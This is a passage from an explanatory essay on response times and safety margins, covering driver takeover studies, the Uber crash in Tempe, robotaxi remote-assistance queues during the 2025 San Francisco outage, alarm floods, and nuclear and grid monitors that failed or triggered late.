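The Department for Transport study also measured how long drivers took to reach a suitable speed. In the congestion scenario, this was the time from the first control input to reaching 45 mph. UCL participants who had been playing Tetris took an average of 4.6 seconds to touch the controls after the request and another 8.7 seconds to reach 45 mph, or about 13 seconds in total. Those with nothing to do beforehand took about 9 seconds in total. The first touch came about a third of the way through the response. Speeding up with the traffic is hardly an emergency, so these times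 don't mean that drivers responded too late.

The roadworks results are harder to use. Timing started 75 metres before the speed-limit sign and ended when the car had slowed to 60 mph. Average times were 14 to 19 seconds at UCL and 3 to 5 seconds at Loughborough. Differences in the simulators or the handover procedure probably explain this gap more than differences between the drivers. At UCL, people with nothing to do took 18.9 seconds, longer than most of the distracted groups, so distraction can't be the main reason for the delay there. Across the study, 16.6% of UCL participants and 10.4% of Loughborough participants did not reach the target speed within 30 seconds. Eye-tracking showed that people rarely checked their mirrors after the request.

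*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task, which is more consistent with the British measurements than with the claim that phone users respond quickly. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, so a change that adds a second to the mean can add several seconds to the slowest responses.

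Because practice affects response times, a participant's eighth takeover in an afternoon is a poor guide to a driver's first in six months. Drivers who hurry in urgent situations may also touch the controls sooner without understanding the situation any better. Vogelpohl and colleagues, in work that the Department for Transport summarizes, found that distracted drivers could switch the automation off fairly quickly but were slower to look at the side mirror and speedometer.

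### When a late driver does no harm

The automatic stop makes the 10-second rule easier to defend. If the driver is reading and takes 24 seconds to respond, the car has already begun to stop by itself. The analysis relies on the car, so nobody needs to show that people always respond within 10 seconds. This design is much better than one that assumes a fast driver, but it works only under certain conditions. Remote assistance for robotaxis uses a similar idea when the car can wait for an answer.

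Regulation 157 requires the system to recognize every situation in which it must hand over control, but the system can still miss one. If the software misclassifies a scene and keeps driving, it issues no request, so neither the driver's 10 seconds to respond nor the automatic stop begins.

The car must also still be able to steer and brake for at least 10 seconds and then for the length of the stop. It might manage this with a dead sensor but not with a failed braking system. The United Nations rules therefore let the car begin stopping immediately after a severe failure. The driver's response matters most in these cases, because the car is least able to stop safely by itself and the driver may have very little time to respond.

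Stopping is a safe fallback only if standing still is safer than moving. A car that can change lanes may reach the hard shoulder. If it can't change lanes, or if traffic or the failure prevents it, it stops in its own lane. Stopping in a live motorway lane is not very safe, because the drivers behind may not notice the car in time.

Finally, the automatic stop protects against a driver who responds late but does little for one who takes over too early, because the automated system switches off once the driver has taken control. If the driver merely takes hold of the wheel after a request, the regulation allows the system to switch off only when it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for instance because their eyes are on the road ahead. But a driver may be looking at the road without yet understanding the situation, and steering or braking while holding the wheel can also end the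 automation. Emergency braking stays available afterwards, which helps with some mistakes, such as failing to notice a stopped car, but not with choosing the wrong lane at roadworks.

A short takeover time can therefore be a bad sign. A driver who spends 9 seconds looking around while the car drives itself may be safer than one who grabs the wheel after 2 seconds, but a study that measures only response time would rank the faster driver higher.

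### Tempe, 18 March 2018

In other systems, the person is the fallback from the start. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing automated driving software on public roads in a modified Volvo, with one employee in the driver's seat. She was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and intervene in an emergency. At 9:58 pm, the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

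| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | – | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognizes an imminent collision; suppresses braking for 1 second without an alert | Looking down |
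| 1 s | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | – |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Steers left |
| 0 s | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 s later |

The software detected the pedestrian early enough but could not predict her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber's operators had encountered such pedestrians on the road and their training covered them.

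Uber had added the one-second suppression because the software raised false alarms, and unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous. During that second, the system would check whether the hazard was real, or the operator would take over. After that, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would only slow gently, without using its full permitted braking to reduce the impact.

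The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be reasonable in a system under development. The suppression was dangerous because no other safeguard was active during it. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph.

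An alert at the start of the suppression would have come too late for the operator to stop the car before it reached the pedestrian. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then roughly 22 metres from her and needed about 21 metres to stop under the hardest braking the road surface allowed. No person could have reacted in the time the car took to travel the remaining metre. The operator's useful cue was the sight of the pedestrian several seconds earlier. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see her and start braking, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

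That window is short even for an operator who is doing the job properly. Undistracted drivers in the British study took about as long to touch the controls after a clear alert, although they had no reason to rush, and an operator with her foot over the brake should be faster. In Tempe, the operator had to spot a pedestrian at night, under street lights but with no alert, decide that the car would not respond to the hazard, and brake. A supervisor may naturally wait to see whether the software will react, and that wait would have used up part of the window.

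The operator's phone streamed a video throughout the trip, and she looked down toward the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. About 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

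A single crash can't show whether the operator was complacent, as ordinary supervisors may become, or undisciplined. She was streaming a video at work, and company policy prohibited phone use. But she had finished three weeks of training, had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and had received an award for her performance a few months before. Research predicts that people will stop watching after repeated trips on which the car drives without trouble. Uber could have discovered her inattention, since it had cameras facing its operators, but it rarely reviewed the video, and about five months before the crash it had removed the second employee from each car. The distinction between complacency and indiscipline matters less for a safety analysis than for assigning blame, because the analysis relied on her attention and nobody was checking it.

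### Cars that need constant supervision

Many cars now combine automatic steering with automatic speed control but require the driver to watch the road throughout. These are driver assistance systems, both legally and technically, and the driver must correct their mistakes immediately. The time available to respond starts when the hazard becomes visible, whether or not the car gives an alert, and the car may not stop automatically if the driver fails to respond in time. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation were part of the probable cause of crashes involving such cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

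Driver assistance systems put the driver in the position that Bainbridge described. They leave the driver with nothing to do for long periods but allow no delay in responding. This makes them harder to supervise than a more capable lane keeping system under Regulation 157, which lets drivers look away and gives them time to take back control.

Regulators and manufacturers have mostly addressed late responses by monitoring the driver. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers driver control assistance systems. It leaves drivers responsible and requires the car to check them for signs of disengagement and warn them. NatCen, a British research institute, reviewed 59 studies of driver assistance and reported recommendations for clearer displays, better training, and sensors that track the driver's eyes, head and hands.

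Monitoring operators addresses inattention more directly than banning phones does, but a monitoring system also takes time to respond. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two employees per car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator after she has looked away from the road for several seconds. This would have caught the 26.5-second glance and probably broken her habit of looking away long before the crash. It might not have helped with the final glance alone. If the camera had waited 3 seconds after she looked down, the alert would have sounded 3 seconds before impact, leaving her about 2 seconds to look up, find the pedestrian and start braking.

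## What happens when many alerts or requests arrive at once?

Remote assistants and control-room operators divide their attention among many machines or alarms, while a driver who gets a takeover request has only one car to deal with. When many machines or alarms need attention at once, a response that normally takes seconds can take far longer.

### The assumption of independence

Analysts often measure a response time for one request at a time. That figure holds for a whole fleet only if requests arrive independently, meaning that a request from one car doesn't make a request from another more likely. Suppose a fleet of robotaxis sends an average of 60 requests a minute and its staff can answer 140 a minute (both figures are invented). If the requests are independent, the number in any one minute follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean, here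 about 8. The staff's capacity is more than ten standard deviations above the average, so an analyst would conclude that requests practically never exceed it.

A common cause removes the protection that comes from requests arriving independently. When a power cut darkens every traffic light in a district, cars throughout the district reach dark intersections and send the same request within minutes of each other. The chance of overload is then about the same as the chance of a large power cut.

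### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger service in driverless cars, Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, described what its cars did.

Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for remote assistance by themselves before an agent replies, the company said in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Dark traffic signals can be an exception. Waymo designed its cars to treat these as four-way stops, but in some cases the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and stays where it is until someone answers.

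The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day outside the areas that still had no power.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and, by the CPUC's definition, could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. After a city hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, put the number of retrievals at 63 or more. It also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, an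 average of nearly two per car.

These figures are less damning than the videos of blocked streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement published days after the outage, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, most crossings would not have involved a long stop. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic or other people's erratic driving.

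Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment as a precaution, and found that they worked in smaller outages. As the fleet grew, the same precaution became a hazard with several hundred cars.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives a different explanation, attributing the stops to a failed cellular network that cut the cars off from their base. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections. The difference matters because extra agents can shorten a queue but can't answer a car they can't reach. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, raised both possibilities soon after the outage. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could compound delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would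 cause.

### Who waited, and for how long

Waymo's filing gives no waiting times for remote assistance during the outage. In its February 2026 letter to Markey, the company said cars receive advice, on average, "a matter of seconds" after requesting it. Markey had also asked for the worst-case time, which Waymo did not give. It did report the median one-way signal delay between car and agent, about 150 milliseconds for American centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

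*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, warns that worst-case transmission delays of 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility may be too slow in a dangerous situation. That may be a fair concern for a moving car, but a car that stands for two minutes has waited 240 times as long as May Mobility's worst case, and a faster network would not fix a shortage of agents.

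The measured waits from that evening come from a different queue, Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders. The city published them in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed for the emergency management, fire and police departments. Between roughly 3 and 8 pm, 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. The calls averaged 5 minutes, but one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

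The city linked Waymo cars to three delays in its fire department's work:

- At the substation fire, the first crew had to move a Waymo car out of the way so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a fire engine or other unit on its way to a building fire in Chinatown. Dispatchers called at 5:43, and ten minutes later one of them was still on hold.

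City staff identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport. The city was careful about what it could prove from these records, because staff keep them to run emergency services, not to study robotaxis, and the outage itself would have delayed many people.

The outage also overloaded the people who might have rescued the cars. Calls to 911 were about 40% above the daily average, and calls for the fire department were up by 58%. Firefighters who can move a stuck car could be counted as a second layer of protection behind the remote assistants. The two layers are independent on an ordinary day, when the second isn't needed, but multiplying their failure probabilities gives the wrong result when one event keeps both groups busy.

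### A queue with invented rates

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 cars. Both figures date from February 2026, so staffing may have been different on the night of the outage. Waymo sets staffing based on past requests by city and time of day, and on projected trips and mileage. This should work well for a busy Friday evening, but a forecast of ordinary demand does not account for the power outage.

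Suppose each of 70 agents needs 30 seconds per request (an invented time). Together they can answer 140 requests a minute. If more arrive than that, the excess accumulates, and a new request has to wait for everything ahead of it:

wait = (arrival rate − capacity) × minutes since the surge began ÷ capacity.

| Requests per minute | Waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
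| 60 | 0 | Almost none |
| 130 | About 6 | Under 3 seconds on average |
| 160 | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 200 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |

At 200 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, a car that sends a request waits more than four minutes before an agent looks at it. If the rate then falls back to 60 requests a minute, the agents need another 7.5 minutes to clear the backlog.

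The row for 130 requests assumes random arrivals and handling times that vary around 30 seconds. It is the most worrying row for a manager, because the staff are working at 93% of capacity but the cars are hardly waiting. A company that watched only waiting times would get almost no warning before they rose sharply, so the number of incoming requests is a much better warning sign.

Handling times can also get longer when many requests arrive at once. An agent looking at a crowded intersection without signals may need 45 seconds instead of 30, which would cut capacity to 93 requests a minute. The staff would then fall behind at 130 requests a minute, a rate that caused no trouble in the table.

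The hypothetical queue can't grow forever, because a car already waiting has no reason to send the same request again. If all 829 cars had one request open at once, 70 agents could answer them in about six minutes. Much longer waits would need another explanation. Perhaps the requests took longer to handle, or cars needed several answers to get through one intersection. Waymo's agents may also answer only the kinds of request they are certified for, and they serve other cities at the same time.

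The order in which agents answer requests also matters. If they take requests as they arrive, a car on a quiet side street can get its answer before one that is blocking an ambulance. Suppose 10 of the 200 requests each minute come from cars in the way of emergency vehicles. Agents who took those first could answer them almost at once, even with hundreds of others waiting, but they would need to know which requests were urgent. Sometimes, too, the car blocking an ambulance can't move until the robotaxi in front of it does. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the outage, and he doubts that a system that treats each car separately can untangle them.

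### Alarm floods

Control rooms had this problem, which engineers call an alarm flood, long before robotaxis did. The best-known case in Britain is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Lightning that morning had upset several parts of the plant. Operators then spent hours trying to keep one unit running while liquid flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut but appeared open on the control system. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none seriously.

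HSE's investigation found that in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. The alarm priorities were little help, because the designers had marked 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms as high priority.

If each alarm had taken an operator one minute to deal with (an invented figure), the two of them would have handled about 21 and left more than 250, so no analyst would credit a response to the 200th. Alarms in a flood differ from a queue of robotaxi requests, though, because most of them are consequences of the same few faults and a skilled operator can ignore many of them, whereas each robotaxi at a dark signal needs its own answer. The flood is harmful because it hides the alarm that matters, and the operator may go most of the available time without noticing it. Even a few alerts can be harmful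 if they call for conflicting actions, as the crews of the 737 MAX found.

Later guidance set limits on alarm rates. In its alarm guide, first published in 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association considers an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes very likely to be acceptable in steady operation. In the ten minutes after a major upset, it considers fewer than 10 alarms manageable and more than 100 definitely excessive. The American standard ISA-18.2, from 2009, has a similar target for steady operation and treats more than 10 alarms in ten minutes for one operator as a flood. If the operators at Milford Haven shared the alarms equally, each received about 13 times that rate.

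Alarm floods need a separate limit because an average can hide them. A plant with 144 alarms a day averages one every ten minutes and meets the target, even if 100 of them come in a single burst. ISA-18.2 therefore also recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time. This still allows about seven hours of floods a month, and those hours are likely to include the upsets in which operator response matters most.

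### Why the average response time is the wrong figure

The same thing happens to response times. In the same invented fleet, 60 requests arrive each minute all day, except during one ten-minute surge at 200 a minute. About 2,450 requests are caught in the surge or its backlog, and they wait just over two minutes on average. This raises the day's average response time from 30 seconds to about 34. Over a year with one such surge, the average is still 30.0 seconds. Even the year's 99.99th percentile would look normal, because fewer than one request in 10,000 was caught in the surge or its backlog.

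Waymo's "matter of seconds" could therefore be perfectly true and still tell a safety analyst almost nothing about 20 December.

A percentile is the usual alternative to a misleading average, but it has to be calculated from the right set of requests. A better figure for the safety analysis is the share of requests answered within the available time during the largest surge that one cause can produce, with the staff who would be on duty. The response time must include the wait before an operator starts on the request. The size of the surge depends on how many machines one event can affect, so last year's busiest hour may be far too low an estimate.

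Suppose a stopped car in the invented surge becomes dangerous after two minutes. Requests sent in the first 3.5 minutes are answered in time, but later ones miss the limit, so about 65% of those sent during the ten minutes are late. The 95th percentile response time is 4.6 minutes, which gives a time margin of minus 2.6 minutes. An analyst who used the day's average of 34 seconds would have found a comfortable margin of plus 86 seconds.

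To keep up with 200 requests a minute, the company would need 100 agents. It could instead make the cars send fewer requests, but only if it did so within those first 3.5 minutes. The credited action then falls to whoever notices the surge and decides to suspend the service or change the cars' instructions. At Waymo that took nearly an hour, from about 5 pm to 5:55 pm. The same arithmetic applies to someone who approves requests from many AI agents, if one fault makes them all send requests at once.

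### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Most of Waymo's changes reduce the number of requests. An internal alert now sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo product director told the March hearing that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). According to SFCTA, the company has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

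Removing the requests is probably a better fix than hiring agents who would sit idle until the next outage. But the cars asked for confirmation because they could be unsure whether to go, and Waymo claims only that they recognize inactive signals confidently "in most contexts". The fix also addresses only one cause of simultaneous requests. An earthquake or a flood could make hundreds of cars stop for a reason that no regional message covers. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, wants regulators to require backup remote operations.

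According to Smart Cities Dive, a legal paper of October 2025 had already proposed that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. Smith, who worked on emergency planning with one of the paper's writers, had specifically called for plans that account for overwhelmed remote assistants. The hotline had also failed earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

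San Francisco asked the CPUC and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises to test them. It also asked for the number, duration and location of stops. Waymo told the CPUC, in response to its questions, that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its rulemaking.

The CPUC's staff nevertheless asked Waymo in May 2026 how it would protect riders during operational disruptions. The company described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders. On 14 August the staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of northern and southern California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the December outage. In the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the staff ruled that objection outside the scope of their review, because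 the DMV decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

The DMV responded to the outage by announcing that it was drafting standards for the responsiveness of remote drivers. To prevent a similar backlog, those standards would also need to cover remote assistance. In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to encounters with construction zones, a separate matter.

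Waymo has not released the data that would show how late the answers were. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that on 9 January 2026 the company declined to tell the CPUC how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the count of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would be able to respond faster.

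## Can an automated monitor be relied on to act in time?

People can deal with only one thing at a time, so they fall behind when requests pile up. An automated monitor can watch thousands of readings at once and act within seconds at any hour. ONR therefore expects safety systems to start automatically in fast-acting faults, typically those that leave less than 30 minutes, and normally considers this more reliable than relying on an operator. It also expects operators to be able to start a safety system but not to cancel one that is acting correctly.

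An automated monitor's time margin also depends on assumptions. The monitor acts only when a reading crosses a threshold, so the threshold must be set to trigger early enough and the sensor must be accurate. The monitor must also be switched on and cover the fault and operating state in question. If its threshold is badly chosen, it will be late every time the same fault occurs, whereas crews vary enough that some will meet even a tight limit.

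### Comanche Peak

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-32* (1993) describes an automatic system that several Westinghouse reactors had to stop boron dilution during hot standby, hot shutdown and cold shutdown. The system tracked the neutron count. If the count rose by a set factor within a set period, the system closed the known paths for unborated water and began to draw borated water from a storage tank. At Comanche Peak, the factor was 2.

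To show that the signal would come soon enough, Westinghouse had to know how much boron would be left when the count doubled. It used a generic curve that related the count to the boron concentration. In late 1991 the plant's owner, Texas Utilities Electric, reviewed the supporting calculations and found it could not justify the curve. Measurements from the plant's Unit 1 suggested that much of the dilution would happen before the signal came.

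The company also found that the analysis treated the factor of 2 as exact. Neutron counts fluctuate at random, and the amplifiers between the detector and the alarm add errors, so the true count could have more than doubled before the instruments registered a doubling.

In the earlier illustrative case, with the system full and one pump running, an alarm at an exact doubling left 17.4 minutes. If the alarm comes only when the true count has risen by a factor of 2.5, the window shrinks to 14.0 minutes, below the 15-minute criterion for operators. The window falls below 15 minutes at a factor of about 2.33, so a 16% error uses up the reserve.

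An automatic system can work with less than 15 minutes, because it needs only enough time for the valves to move and the borated water to arrive. The concern at Comanche Peak was that the shutdown margin could be gone before even the automatic system had ended the dilution.

In February 1992 the company declared the system inoperable and gave its staff two ways to operate without it. They could verify that the valves that might admit unborated water were closed and secured, first within four hours of entering one of the three shutdown states and then every 14 days. Or they could limit the supply to one pump in cold shutdown, brief every crew on the signs of a dilution and how to stop it, and check the neutron count every 15 minutes.

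Under the second option, people would do the monitor's job by checking the count every 15 minutes. In the illustrative full system, a count that doubled just after one check could go unnoticed for almost 15 of the 17.4 minutes. With the system drained, the whole dilution takes 12.6 minutes and could happen between two checks. Comanche Peak's volumes and flows would give different figures, and an alert crew might notice a rise well before the count doubled. Closing the valves still looks like a much better option, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a rise.

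The company told the NRC in March 1992 that it had found no readily available way to make the system operable again. That December, NRC staff met with Westinghouse and the owners of the other plants that used the system. They concluded that it was unreliable because the instruments could not indicate a true doubling with enough certainty. The NRC warned that every pressurized-water reactor relying on a doubling signal might have the same problem, including those where the signal only sounded an alarm for operators.

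A routine test would probably have missed the error in the curve, because the valves would have closed as designed if a technician had fed the system a doubled signal. The mistake was in the calculation linking a doubled signal to the state of the core, and the company found it by checking that calculation.

### The trip that might not come

A monitor can also measure the wrong quantity. In a boiling water reactor, steam goes straight from the reactor vessel to the turbine, and a pressure regulator keeps the pressure steady by adjusting the valves between them. If the regulator fails and opens the valves fully, steam rushes out and the pressure drops. Bubbles then form throughout the water in the vessel and raise its level. General Electric's safety analysis assumed that the water would reach a high-level sensor, which would trip the turbine and so shut down the reactor.

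General Electric corrected this in a notice dated 29 March 2005, which the NRC's *Part 21 Reports* lists as "Potential to Exceed Low Pressure Technical Specification Safety Limit". A newer computer code predicted that the water would swell less. At some plants the event would instead continue until low steam pressure closed the main isolation valves, which also shuts down the reactor. By then vessel pressure could have fallen below 785 pounds per square inch while the reactor was still above about a quarter of full power, a combination the plants' operating licences prohibited.

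The NRC's *Summary of December 12, 2005, Category 2 Meeting with the BWROG* (2006) records why the reactor owners' group did not think the fuel was in danger. As pressure falls, the fuel's actual power drops, while the power it can produce before the water stops cooling it properly rises, so the margin grows. No plant had changed any settings, and the NRC agreed that there was no immediate threat to the public. A pressure regulator had failed open at the Peach Bottom plant without violating the limit, and that event had prompted the review.

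The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, objected that the calculations used to protect the fuel had never covered high power at low pressure, so nobody could rule out damage. It quoted a 2007 letter in which NRC staff worried that the heat stored in the fuel might damage some of it, and that without an automatic shutdown, operators might have "insufficient time to recognize the condition".

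Later evidence supports the owners. PSEG Nuclear's *License Amendment Request* (2020), for the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey, reports that in tests of three types of fuel, the power at which cooling begins to deteriorate rose as pressure fell, so the old limit was probably stricter than this event required. But settling the matter plant by plant took a long time. According to UCS, the first request to revise the limit came at the end of 2012, and 28 of the 34 American boiling water reactors eventually received approval for a lower pressure.

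The original mistake matters more to the timing of a monitor than the dispute about fuel damage does. The analysis credited the high-level trip with ending the event, even though at some plants the water might never reach the sensor. The trip itself was neither slow nor broken.

### The alarms that stopped on 14 August 2003

The blackout that cut power to tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada began in the northern Ohio territory of the utility FirstEnergy. *August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traces how FirstEnergy's control room lost its alarms without the operators noticing.

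| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives; the alarm software stalls soon afterwards |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and its programs move to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | The first 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:08 | Computer staff finish restarting the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second line trips |
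| 15:41 | A third line trips for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line trips and the cascade begins |
| 16:13 | The cascade is over, with more than 508 generating units lost |

The computer staff had received automatic pages about the servers, but they did not tell the operators. After the restart, their diagnostics showed every program running, and they did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again. One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, though he may have written the entry later, and there is no sign that he told anyone at the time.

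The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data, so an operator who knew about the failure could have searched the screens by hand. Nobody did, because operators see no alarms when the alarm system has failed, just as they see none when the grid is healthy. When the neighbouring utility AEP called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had tripped and reconnected, FirstEnergy's operators answered that they had no alarm and saw no problem.

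The delay used up most of the available time. A working alarm would have alerted the operators at 15:05, an hour before the Sammis-Star line tripped. They recognized that something was wrong at 15:42, which left 24 minutes. The time available may have been shorter, because the task force also thought that by 15:46 even a large cut in demand might have come too late. If so, the operators had 4 minutes to act, and a working alarm would have given them 40. The usual 30 minutes for making the grid secure again after losing a line had already run out at 15:35.

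It is less certain whether the operators would have used the extra time. To save the grid, they would have had to disconnect customers using about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for that and could disconnect few customers remotely. Its operators had never trained for such an emergency in a simulator, and they did not try to disconnect anyone in the 24 minutes they had.

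Another monitor failed the same afternoon at MISO, the regional body that oversaw FirstEnergy's grid. MISO normally ran software every five minutes to estimate the state of the network, but an analyst turned off the automatic trigger while he fixed a data problem, forgot to turn it back on, and went to lunch. His colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but the software then failed again because it still listed a tripped line as in service. It returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

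MISO also did not monitor the first line to trip as a critical location. It received a signal that circuit breakers had opened, but its operators had to look up which line the breakers belonged to, and they missed it.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard *TOP-010-1(i)* requires American grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives the example of a "heartbeat" monitor, which raises an alert when a regular signal stops. It adds that a stalled alarm processor must not also disable this monitor.

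How useful a heartbeat is depends on what produces it. A heartbeat that confirmed only that the alarm program was running would have been useless at FirstEnergy after 15:08, when the program was running but producing no alarms. A test alarm sent all the way to the operators' screens every few minutes would have exposed the failure.

### What an earlier trigger costs

At Comanche Peak, lowering the threshold to avoid a dangerously late signal would have risked unnecessarily starting the system and injecting boron into the reactor, which the NRC said would disrupt operation.

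The dilution example shows how steep the trade-off can be. Using invented figures, suppose the detector registers an average of 20 neutrons a minute when nothing is wrong, and the monitor compares each minute's count with that average. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, chance alone will sometimes push a count over the threshold. The windows below are for the full system with one pump and leave out the minute spent counting.

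| Alarm factor | Time from alarm to criticality | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23.0 min | About 31 a day |
| 2 | 17.4 min | About one every 13 days |
| 2.5 | 14.0 min | About one every 150 years |

Lowering the factor from 2.5 to 1.5 gains 9 minutes but makes the monitor unusable, because it produces 31 false alarms a day. Averaging over a longer period, with two-minute counts, would reduce that to about 1.4 a day but add up to a minute of delay. A stronger signal would help more, because the random variation shrinks relative to the average as the count grows. The choice of threshold therefore depends heavily on the quality of the sensor. Monitors on AI agents involve the same trade-off between delay and false alarms.

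Hope Creek's owner, PSEG Nuclear, faced this choice. It considered closing the isolation valves at a higher pressure, so that the reactor would shut down before the pressure reached the limit. Simulator runs showed that the valves would then be more likely to close after other shutdowns as well, which would cut the reactor off from its normal means of removing heat. An operator can prevent this by turning a switch in time. The earlier trigger would have solved a problem that did not threaten the fuel, but it would have given the crew a new deadline. PSEG Nuclear instead asked to lower the limit to 585 pounds per square inch.

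A false activation can do far more harm than a nuisance shutdown. The relays that protect power lines respond to high current and low voltage, which usually mean a short circuit. On 14 August 2003, the Sammis-Star line was overloaded and its voltage had sagged, so its relay disconnected it as if it had a short circuit. Over the next five minutes, relays on many other important lines reacted to overloads in the same way and spread the blackout. The relays acted quickly, as designed, which left nobody time to correct the mistake. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started.

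That is an argument for automation as well as against it. Some other regions had automatic schemes that disconnected customers when the voltage dropped too far. The task force thought that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand before the Sammis-Star line tripped, by hand or automatically, could have prevented the wider blackout. Northern Ohio had fast automatic devices to protect individual lines, but few to protect the grid as a whole.

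False alarms also change what people do. With one false alarm every 13 days of shutdown and real dilutions as rare as Khericha found them, nearly every alarm a crew heard would be false. The crew might understandably start to ignore them, which would be a mistake. False alarms had much the same effect on the operators at Palo Verde, and they led Uber to suppress its car's emergency braking.

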